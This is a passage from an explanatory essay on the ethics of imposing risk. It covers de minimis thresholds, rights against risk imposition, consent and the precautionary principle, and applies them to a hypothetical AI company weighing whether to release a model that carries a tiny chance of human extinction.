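Smith tries to save the principle by applying its limit to something other than probability. He first describes two more cases in which a limit on probability gives the wrong result. In one, a man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One house in 10,000 in his area has asbestos in the walls, and half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown. If the limit is one in 15,000, the principle does not let him ignore the risk of asbestos. But it lets him ignore the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos, which are each one in 20,000. Whether he may ignore the danger therefore depends on whether he describes it as one risk or two.

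The other case is a death lottery. Someone draws a ticket from a barrel and, if it is the marked one, kills an innocent person. With enough tickets, the probability of a death falls below any threshold we might set, but nobody running the lottery could decently ignore the risk.

Smith proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have delayed the bus, such as a breakdown. If the marked ticket comes out of the barrel, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to come out. A fatal accident on the way to the shop can therefore be negligible when a death in the lottery is not, even if the accident is more probable.

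To make this precise, Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, written ab, which starts at 0 for outcomes that need no special explanation. For any two outcomes X and Y,

ab(X or Y) = the lower of ab(X) and ab(Y)

Finding asbestos of either color is as abnormal as finding whichever color is less abnormal, so nobody can make a danger negligible by splitting it into pieces. The decision-maker drops every outcome more abnormal than a chosen threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected value in the usual way.

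The same formula can treat a large risk as negligible when safety depends on many things going right. Smith imagines a damaged building whose roof will collapse if any one of its 20 supports fails. Each failure would need a special explanation, so by the formula a collapse is at least as abnormal as the least abnormal of these failures, and its risk may count as negligible. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open.

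Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* ("Normic" is Smith's term for risk understood as a matter of normality.) First, the playground argument works just as well if the child's condition is abnormal as well as rare. Second, some abnormal dangers are cheap to deal with. Addison's disease, for example, can kill, but doctors treat it with inexpensive cortisone. Third, the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. An extremely high level of radon in a building is more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate level, so someone who followed Smith could end up worrying about moderate levels and ignoring extreme ones.

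Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that abnormality always depends on the evidence. A patient with symptoms of a disease shouldn't ignore the possibility of having it, because the symptoms need explaining too. Low average radon levels don't make a high level in one building especially hard to explain, but a high level would be hard to explain if inspectors had thoroughly tested the building materials and cleared them.

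In the playground case, Smith is willing to say that the two paints really are equal for someone entitled to ignore the rare child, but he also offers a compromise in which the ignored risk breaks ties. This restores dominance, because the analyst chooses the harmless paint when the two are otherwise equal. But it gives the child little protection, because if the analyst also had to consider cost and paint B, which can cause cancer, were a dollar cheaper, there would be no tie to break and she would choose paint B.

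Smith also thinks that people are sometimes right to ignore an extreme outcome. A shopper whose route passes diplomatic buildings might conceivably hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and so cause a nuclear war. She should still choose between shops by distance and price. This argument is convincing, but it relies on her knowing a lot about ordinary drives to the shops.

### One risk shared by everyone

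Many limits used in practice concern the risk to a single person. Imagine two cases. In the first, everyone on Earth eats a food additive that gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. In the second, an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people together.

| | Food additive | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
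| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What will almost certainly happen | Between 7,700 and 8,300 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that everybody dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |

Limits on individual risk and on expected deaths treat the additive and the model alike. A limit on the probability of an outcome for the whole population separates them, but with a strange result. Nobody may ignore the additive, which is practically certain to kill thousands of people, but a company with a limit of one in 100,000 may ignore the chance that the model ends the human race, because the model will very probably kill nobody.

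Someone who counts only people now alive, and counts every death equally, will consider the two products equally bad. There is even some reason to prefer the model, since it would very probably hurt no one. But extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake and no later generations, whereas the survivors of 8,000 deaths could ban the additive and compensate the victims' families. A regulator who checks only each person's chance of dying will not consider these differences.

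Smith's asbestos problem also applies to the release. Suppose the company's safety team lists 20 separate ways the model could cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of one in two million. If the limit is one in a million, the team could ignore all 20, although their combined probability is about one in 100,000. Smith's own version of the rule wouldn't allow this. It would also require the company to have evidence that makes a catastrophe hard to explain, such as extensive tests that would have exposed the danger. If the developers don't understand why their model behaves as it does, a disaster could be very surprising without being abnormal in Smith's sense.

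The principle helps the company only if a catastrophe is very improbable, and many researchers deny that. Several prominent estimates of the danger from AI as a whole lie between about 3% and 25%. Spreading the lowest of these evenly over a thousand releases gives 3 in 100,000 for each release, which is thirty times a limit of one in a million. A firm that sells a simple translation program can reasonably leave human extinction off the agenda, but the directors in the release case would first have to show that the risk is below the limit, which requires examining it.

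## Rights against being exposed to risk, and consent

Suppose the directors conclude that the model's expected benefits outweigh its risks. Someone who will never use the model could still object, without disputing the figures, that the company has no business gambling with her life. She claims a right not to be endangered for other people's purposes. The weighing principle does not account for such a right because it only compares total benefits with total risks.

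Hansson's own theory, published in 2003 and developed in a 2013 book, starts from this objection. He proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* moral right, one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm to, for example, their health or property. On his account, others may expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

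### From weighing to a fair exchange of risks

Hansson reaches this criterion by starting with the weighing principle and repairing each rule when he finds a case that breaks it.

| People may expose someone to a risk only if... | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|
| the total benefits outweigh it | A factory's neighbours can bear all the pollution for other people's profit |
| the benefits to her outweigh it | She could stop all car traffic, since most strangers' journeys do nothing for her |
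| the benefits to her outweigh it, or several people run the same risk in a system that benefits her | People could not exchange different risks, such as those from two different factories |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| it belongs to an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary |

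A stranger's drive across town slightly raises a woman's chance of dying in an accident and gives her no benefit. But if everyone may drive, she may drive too, and that freedom is probably worth more to her than the added danger. The risks are reciprocal, because drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another.

The exchange can also be less direct. She may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while people who do buy it live beside a distant factory whose product she uses. Each group then bears a small danger for the other's benefit. Someone who never drives may still gain from traffic because lorries bring food to the shops.

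The word "equitable" rules out a society where a protected class leaves all the hazardous jobs to a lower class that is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. A traffic equivalent might be a city where the rich drive while the poor walk along roads without pavements and get slightly cheaper bread in return.

Hansson adds that a good enough system overrides the right against being exposed to risk without cancelling it. This would explain why a driver who is entitled to be on the road still owes pedestrians care, and owes something more to one she injures. Hansson's criterion also requires a decision-maker to justify exposing a particular person to a risk, whereas in traditional risk analysis, as he describes it, an analyst justifies accepting the risk in the abstract.

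Judging a system is different from judging a single act within it. A drunk driver could say that he is taking part in traffic, which benefits everybody. The natural reply is that the system includes its rules, which forbid drunk driving. This reply depends heavily on whether the activity has adequate rules. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, raises a different worry, that some pedestrians and cyclists never drive and so don't impose on drivers the risk that drivers impose on them. If we count wider exchanges to make up for this, it becomes hard to tell whether the risks people impose on one another balance.

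### Wronging someone without hurting them

It isn't obvious that a risk can violate a right if nothing bad happens. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear. Even so, a bystander would have been entitled to use force to stop the player, and the act would have been unjustified however much the player enjoyed it.

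Steigleder reviews several explanations. The philosopher Stephen Perry originally argued that risks are not harms, because talk of risk only reflects ignorance. If a toxin sickens only the quarter of a factory's workers who have a certain constitution, the others were never going to be hurt. Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk is itself a harm, so passengers are worse off as soon as their airline lets a defective plane take off. John Oberdiek compares risks to hidden traps, which reduce the places where a person can safely step even if she doesn't know about them. Steigleder replies that holes dug for roadworks also restrict where people can walk, without violating anyone's rights if the holes are well marked, so what matters is the danger of falling in.

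His own explanation relies on what people can know when they act. A man finds a pistol on a table, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger without knowing whether it is loaded. The pistol is empty, so there was no danger, but he still acted wrongly because a reasonable person would have had to assume it might be loaded. If this is right, a company that released a dangerous-looking model without adequate grounds for thinking it safe could not defend itself by pointing out that no harm resulted.

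### The problem of paralysis

Making toast has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If the neighbour has a right against every such risk, almost any ordinary activity infringes somebody's rights. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to avoid this conclusion and finds serious practical problems with both.

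A right against being exposed to risk could have a threshold, so that it covers only risks above a certain probability. Most people already think roughly this way. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* observes that it seems wrong to drive with a one-in-ten chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable with a one-in-a-billion chance. But Robert Nozick, who defended a strict theory of rights, pointed out that his tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation. A theory that counts such small harms gives no obvious way to decide which small probabilities to ignore.

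Thresholds also have strange implications. If the limit is one in 500,000, a man can play Russian roulette on somebody and stay below it by first picking his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. Smith also discusses a case from David McCarthy in which a polluter can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between these two figures permits dumping in the river but not the pond, though the chance of harming somebody downstream is about 63%.

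The other way out is to keep the right against every risk but let people infringe it for a good enough reason, provided they compensate those they expose. McCarthy defends keeping the right while allowing such infringements, noting that a dying man may take a stranger's medicine without asking, though the stranger has a right to it. Smith answers that people usually make toast for a small pleasure, and a right that can be infringed to satisfy a desire for toast isn't worth much. Compensation would also be hopeless to administer, since a driver crossing a city would owe a fraction of a penny to everyone she passed. Holm concludes that the problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can give a satisfactory account of the threshold.

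#### Risks that people may normally take

Steigleder thinks we should not treat every risk as forbidden and then look for exceptions, because people have a right to act as well as a right to safety. He therefore divides risks into two kinds. "F-risks", for freedom, are those where a general ban would restrict people too much. Some involve only mild or repairable harm. Someone with a cold need not always isolate herself, and a reader may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can afford to replace it, though not if it is a signed first edition. Other F-risks could kill, but the person imposing them can control them by taking care. Steigleder puts attentive driving in this group.

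All other risks are "W-risks", for well-being, which people may not impose without a special justification. One justification is that the people affected agree, and another is that a more important right takes priority. The third, which he calls "normative inevitability", covers practices that prevent greater risks than they create, when society has no other acceptable way to prevent those greater risks. Society must then act as insurer for those who get hurt. A risk with catastrophic potential is always a W-risk, even if it seems controllable.

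This deals with toast and colds, but it is less convincing for driving, because even a careful driver can have a heart attack at the wheel. Steigleder requires only that the driver be "sufficiently certain" of not hurting anyone, which looks like a probability threshold again.

Smith proposes to keep the right but change what counts as a risk, using the idea of abnormality that he also applies to very small risks. If the revolver goes off, no special explanation is needed, however many empty revolvers were in the pile, but if making toast kills the neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as a fault in the wiring. This difference separates the two cases better than the player's intentions do. A man with a broken toaster might agree to play low-risk roulette on somebody because a third party has promised him toast. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly better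 than playing for thrills.

However, a right based on normality would also face the problem raised by the damaged roof with 20 supports, since the people under that roof surely have a complaint.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so a million people's small conveniences can't add up to outweigh one person's death. The theory therefore appeals to people who dislike the weighing principle.

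For contractualists, it matters whether people object to a risk before or after they know its outcome. Suppose a million people take a pill that cures a miserable cold but kills one user in a million. Beforehand, each of them might reasonably want it. Afterwards, one person is probably dead, and his complaint is far stronger than that of anyone who would otherwise have had a cold. If contractualists go by the later complaints, they have to forbid nearly every useful activity, because most such activities eventually kill someone, and the problem of paralysis returns. If they go by the earlier ones, they permit exposures that improve each person's prospects, which brings them close to Hansson's view.

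Hansson has another doubt about theories based on what people would agree to in an ideal bargaining situation. Bargainers would not all have to adopt the same rule for dealing with uncertainty. John Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize expected well-being. Rawls's bargainers might refuse to let the company release its model, while Harsanyi's would go back to comparing pL with B. Hansson says that if bargainers agree only because they all use the same rule, the rule has settled the question.

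### A patient's consent and a public's

One way to address imposed risk is to ask people for their consent, which is now standard in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this requirement replaced trust in the doctor's judgment over the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

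Informed consent suits a patient because the decision is mostly about her own body. She can refuse an operation even if the man in the next bed accepts it. But pressure can still undermine her consent. Steigleder compares a surgeon whose patient will die without a risky operation with an employer whose worker accepts exposure to dangerous chemicals because he can't otherwise feed his family. The patient and the worker both agree under pressure, but the surgeon didn't create the danger, whereas the employer could make the work safer and exploits the worker if she doesn't.

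Some writers have proposed using informed consent to legitimize the risks of technology, a proposal that Asveld (2006) examines in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that such attempts fail because technological projects affect people as a group. A town cannot build a chemical plant only for the residents who want it. If every resident has a veto, one refusal stops the plant, and if people can also veto one another's cars and coal stoves, the result is what Hansson elsewhere calls "a society of stalemates". If residents have no veto, some of them will face the danger without having agreed to it. Hansson wouldn't call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström).

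Häggström thinks the closest parallel to releasing a superhumanly capable AI may be geoengineering, which is large-scale intervention in the climate. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examined the role of consent in geoengineering in 2016. If a government sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, a farmer who feared losing rain could not opt out. Häggström accepts that individual consent won't work for projects on this scale.

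He concludes that AI companies need collective consent, through elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw nothing like this happening. He also thinks the companies would need this consent even if nobody died, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

A vote of this sort would still leave a minority exposed against its will. Democracies routinely do this, for instance when they build motorways or conscript soldiers, but many also protect some rights from majority vote. It isn't clear whether a majority should be able to impose a risk to everyone's life or whether such a right should prevent it. An informed vote would at least give the decision an authority that a company's board doesn't have, and the losers could campaign to reverse it, unless a catastrophe happened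 first.

### The company's release under Hansson's test

The release would expose everyone alive to risk, so the prima facie right applies. The company therefore has to show that the exposure is part of an equitable system that works to each person's advantage.

Drivers impose risks on one another, but a farmer in Malawi doesn't impose any risk on the company's directors comparable to the one they would impose on him. Rival AI companies are somewhat like drivers because they impose similar risks on each other, while the rest of humanity bears those risks without imposing similar ones. Hansson's criterion doesn't require the risks exchanged to be identical, though, and the company could argue that the farmer benefits from modern technology as a whole, including AI. This is a fair point, but an exchange of risks is normally worthwhile because most people survive to enjoy its benefits, and nobody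 would survive an extinction.

The model that would save 100,000 lives also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Averaged over 8 billion people, each person's chance of being saved is 1 in 80,000, about twelve times the chance of being killed. Releasing the model could therefore be to each person's advantage if the medicine reaches everyone. But someone whose country has no clinics to deliver the medicine would bear the same risk of death and get little benefit. If the risk were one in 10,000, even the average person would be more likely to be killed than saved.

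Shareholders and paying customers would gain first and most. The company could make the release more equitable by selling cheaply in poor countries or sharing its profits, so unequal benefits are a reason to change the terms of the release more than a reason to forbid it.

Steigleder wants society to insure risky practices, but nobody could compensate the victims after extinction. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) mentions that Microsoft has promised to pay the legal costs of users of some of its AI tools if the output infringes copyright. No firm can make a similar promise about extinction, though it could pay people in advance. If each person wanted ten dollars to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, the company would owe the world's 8 billion people 80 billion dollars. If the chance were one in a thousand and the price rose in proportion, it would owe 80 trillion.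 Even then, people who didn't want to accept the money would have a complaint, because the company would be imposing the risk on them without their consent.

The developers' best reply is that they have more permission than this suggests. Companies introduced the motor car and electricity lawfully, without a referendum. Elected governments could have stopped both technologies but chose to regulate them, and nearly everyone's life improved. On this view, AI is the latest product of a system that people have accepted for generations. Steigleder's third justification partly supports the developers, because medical AI could reduce risks of disease that are much greater than the risk the model adds.

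But he also warns that a justified practice doesn't justify every risk people take within it. A modern economy may need financial markets without needing every danger that traders create. A company that could get most of the medical benefit from a narrower model, or from the same model after another year of testing, can't claim that the extra risk was inevitable. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving many people could conceivably justify imposing a smaller risk on others, but only in an emergency. He excludes practices that impose such risks permanently, and a company that plans to release one model after another is doing something closer to such a practice.

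The appeal to elected governments has a different weakness. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, and the rest can't vote out a Congress that lets those companies proceed. A comparison with carbon emissions, which also cross borders, gives the developers little support. Few people think a country needs the world's permission to run a power station, but the harm from one station is small, and many people consider the total harm from emissions an injustice. A government's failure to prohibit something is also weak evidence that voters approve of it, particularly if they have heard little about the risk.

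The release could pass Hansson's test if the risk were tiny, the benefits reached everyone and public rules governed the whole process. If the risk were a few per cent, distributing the benefits better wouldn't be enough, because hardly anyone's share would be worth that much danger to them. The exceptions would be people who are already close to death and expect the model to save them.

### People who depend on the company's decision

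Douglas and colleagues approach the same problem through domination, which republican political theorists define as arbitrary power over other people. Power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules limit its use. Drawing on work by Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, they describe a risk as dominating if the people exposed depend on a more powerful decision-maker and can't limit or control that person's ability to expose them.

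The main example is a developer that runs self-driving taxis in a suburb. The passengers depend on the developer, but they chose to ride and it is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. They can't keep the cars off their roads except by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic laws limit how the developer makes the cars behave. The developer therefore dominates them, but not its passengers.

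In the release case, the company's customers resemble the passengers and everyone else resembles the pedestrians. But someone who distrusts the taxis can avoid the danger to passengers by not getting in, while a customer who cancels her subscription is still exposed to a catastrophe.

Douglas and colleagues think that laws can prevent dependence from becoming domination, and so can the decision-maker's own responsibilities, such as a duty to reduce the risk and to answer for it afterwards. Laws seem a much better safeguard here, because a company can rewrite its own safety policy, and it can't answer to anyone after a catastrophe that nobody survives. Domination also doesn't depend on the size of the danger, so a regulator with real powers could end the company's arbitrary control over everybody's safety and still approve a release that was too risky.

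### A public demand to be asked

On October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, calls for prohibiting that development until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The institute later listed more than 134,000 signatures.

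The second condition requires something like Häggström's collective consent, but the statement uses the looser term "buy-in". Buy-in gives no individual a veto, so it avoids the stalemate that Hansson describes, but it leaves open whose support counts, how strong it must be and who would measure it. Because both conditions must hold, neither public support nor scientists' agreement that a system is safe would be enough alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, since the public could refuse even a safe superintelligence.

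The institute also commissioned a poll, which Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that the companies had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "We did", but the institute had asked only Americans. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes further than the figures, because people who don't support unregulated development may want regulation or have no opinion. The poll is good evidence that the companies lack the public's support, but it falls well short of the informed vote that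 Häggström has in mind.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the demand to Congress. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge* (2026) reports that their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison.

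The bill is stricter than the statement, because a public that came to want superintelligence would have to get the law repealed. Whether either proposal would affect the company in the release case depends on how capable its model is. Congress would be deciding for billions of people who never elected it whether it stopped the release or allowed it. Stopping it seems to need less authority, since refusing a gamble exposes no one to a new danger. But a patient in Lagos whose only hope was a drug the model might have discovered would have had no vote on that decision either.

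## The precautionary principle

People who want to halt work on superintelligence are asking developers to hold back before anyone has proved that it would be dangerous. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a serious threat can justify protective action before there is full scientific proof. People usually summarize the principle as "better safe than sorry", but governments have adopted narrower versions, and philosophers have proposed some much stricter ones for catastrophes.

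### What governments have agreed to

The principle goes back at least to German environmental laws of the 1970s. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for inaction but doesn't specify what a government should do. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, notes that a principle this weak would not necessarily rule out such experiments.

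The European Union put the principle into its founding treaty the same year, and the European Commission explained how to use it in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The treaty mentions the principle only in relation to the environment, but the Commission also applies it to human, animal and plant health. Officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as they can get. Any measure they then take must meet six requirements, which a regulator could adapt to the release case roughly as follows.

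| A precautionary measure should be | What this could mean for a new AI model |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the chosen level of protection | Block the dangerous abilities, if that is enough, and leave the rest of the model on sale |
| Non-discriminatory | Treat an equally capable foreign model the same way |
| Consistent with similar measures already taken | Demand about as much evidence as for earlier models with similar abilities |
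| Based on the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting | Count the patients who would wait longer for treatments |
| Subject to review as new data arrive | Set a date for reconsidering the restriction |
| Able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence | Make the company run the tests |

The European Commission would keep a measure in place only while the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. Deciding what level of risk is too high is a political judgment, and sometimes the right answer is not to act, according to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, a report by the EU's research news service. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, explains that consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. As a precaution,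 authorities can instead require the producer to prove that a product is safe, but only case by case.

### Different standards for science and policy

Hansson's defence of this official version starts from how scientists treat new claims. They demand strong evidence before accepting one, because later research will build on it and an error could mislead people for years. Most policy can rely on what scientists have already accepted. But sometimes the evidence for a danger is strong enough to justify protecting people, even though it is too weak for scientists to accept the danger as a fact. Officials can then act on the data directly.

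He illustrates this with a baby cream. Researchers feed pigs a product containing nanoparticles that are also found in certain baby creams, and some of the pigs develop liver cancer. Toxicologists find no sign that the particles pass through healthy skin, but nobody has data on skin affected by infection or disease. No scientist could claim from this evidence that the cream causes cancer, but a safety agency could still reasonably take the particles out of skin products until somebody finds out whether it does.

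The case is easy because parents can buy another cream. If this cream were the only treatment for a dangerous skin disease, the agency's decision would be much harder, and the weakness of the evidence would matter more.

Hansson thinks regulators should use the same types of evidence as scientists and judge its strength in the same way, differing only in how much evidence they require before acting. A safety engineer does this when she closes a lift because of slight signs that a cable is damaged.

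In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson, Hansson and colleagues (2002) answer critics who call the principle unscientific by pointing out that two regulators can agree completely about what the evidence shows and still disagree about whether it is enough to act on. They answer the charge that the principle is only a value judgment by arguing that waiting for full proof is a value judgment too. In pure science, it is usually worse to announce an effect that doesn't exist than to miss one that does. But when a toxicologist tests drinking water, missing a poison may be worse for the people who drink it than reporting one that isn't there.

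Some critics think the official version is too weak to matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers it trivial because everybody already follows it. But the tobacco company Philip Morris did not follow it in 1993, when it set up an ostensibly independent organization to cast doubt on the dangers of passive smoking. One of the organization's arguments was that nobody should act against a suspected hazard without full proof. The principle has also made a difference in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and parts of those restrictions would have had no legal basis without the principle.

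### Three limits on the official version

Hansson accepts that the principle does not help when equally important goals conflict. Insecticides poison farm workers and damage the environment, but giving them up can lead to crop failure or more malaria. Some cancer treatments can cause cancer. If people may die whichever option a regulator chooses, she needs another way to compare the dangers.

A precaution also has to change when the science does. In July 1974, eleven researchers who worked with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues to put off two types of experiment because some of the new molecules might be hazardous. Researchers used the pause to study the dangers. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they concluded that the dangers were manageable, and they went back to work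 with agreed safeguards. Twenty years later Paul Berg, who had helped start the pause, wrote with Maxine Singer that scientists had since done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

The moratorium was narrow and short, and it gave researchers time to answer the question that had worried them. Hansson objects instead to the EU's later rules on genetically modified organisms, which still reflect the uncertainties of the 1970s although biologists now understand the technology far better. Hansson says this is because the EU ignored its own requirement to review precautions in the light of new data, not because of the precautionary principle, which people often blame.

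Finally, there has to be specific evidence of the danger. Any food might have an undiscovered harmful effect, so that possibility is no reason to avoid one food rather than another. Much of the dispute about AI catastrophe is over whether there is specific evidence for it.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Environmental campaigners often want a stronger precautionary principle than the official version. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the potentially harmful activity.

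Philosophers have looked for a more exact rule for catastrophes. One candidate is *maximin*, short for "maximize the minimum", which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require any probabilities, but it is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option will yield 7 or 6 and another will yield 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

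The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have outcomes they could not accept, and those outcomes must be realistic. Buying home insurance fits quite well, since a homeowner hardly misses the premium and could not accept losing the house.

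The cautious option isn't always obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the possible results are as follows.

| | Only iron acetate can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
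|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst result is −12 and the worst result of adding the chemical is −17. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one possible in the same column. Adding the chemical can fall short of that best result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so adding it is the better choice under this rule. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, but this is an odd sort of caution, because it gives up a chance to save the lake in order to avoid a further loss that occurs only if the lake is doomed.

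Daniel Steel and Paul Bartha have proposed a rule that does use probabilities. Under it, a decision-maker must choose whichever option has the lowest probability of catastrophe, and may consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, tests this rule on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the physics laboratory CERN first ran in 2008. A few critics feared it would create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong and that CERN was right to go ahead. But CERN could not be absolutely certain that the critics were wrong, so the rule would have forbidden the experiment however much physicists stood to learn.

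CERN could have avoided this result by ignoring risks with a probability below some limit. But if the limit is exact, one more dissenting professor could raise the probability just above it, and then no benefit would justify the experiment. If the limit is vague, CERN could accept one tiny increase after another until it had accepted a risk it should clearly have refused. The only other possibility Stefánsson sees is that the rule sometimes permits no option.

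The German philosopher Hans Jonas wanted an absolute ban on risking human extinction. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, objects that every option carries some slight risk of extinction, so the ban can't help anyone choose. Steel and Bartha's rule survives this objection because it compares the risks, but it still gives even the smallest difference in the chance of extinction priority over everything else.

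### Does the principle forbid everything?

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Under this principle, governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He does not object to the Rio version.

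One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion would kill more than 100 people a year. The proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six people. Expensive regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to a death, so the new limit might kill as many as 30 people a year. Higher water bills could also drive some households to private wells, which have high levels of arsenic. A regulator who must avoid every possible risk to health therefore can't adopt the new limit or keep the old one.

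The same happens with new medicines, since long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good ones from people who need them. Sunstein suspects that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they fear losses more than they value equal gains and think of nature as safer than technology.

Sandin and colleagues reply that the fault lies in looking at too small a part of the problem, which would undermine any decision rule. They say regulators should also apply the principle to their own precautions. This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a regulator who follows it will find the risks on both sides and still have to choose.

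A better reply is that most versions of the principle cover only severe threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel turns this reply into a test, accepting a version of the principle only if it doesn't also recommend against the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass, he thinks regulators should choose the cheapest. He also reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. Many had involved no regulation at all, and one consisted of warning labels on products containing saccharin. By contrast, long delays in responding to real hazards had often done serious harm. These cases are good evidence that regulators of chemicals and pollution tend to act too late, but weaker evidence about a technology as new as advanced AI.

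Sunstein would probably say, rightly, that anyone who compares the two sides like this has given up the strong principle. That leaves a requirement to take uncertain catastrophes seriously and some way of weighing them against other harms.

Critics also call the principle ill-defined and absolutist. Sandin and colleagues partly concede the first complaint, saying that to make the principle usable, its defenders must specify which threats it covers, how much evidence it requires, what measures it calls for and whether these are compulsory. To illustrate the second complaint, Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring with a 1-in-10¹⁹ lifetime risk of cancer, which the principle would supposedly ban. But they found no authoritative version that demands action without particular evidence of a hazard. They also suggest combining the principle with a *de minimis* limit, which would allow the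 food colouring but introduce all the difficulties of deciding which risks are small enough to ignore.

### Trading a little risk for a benefit

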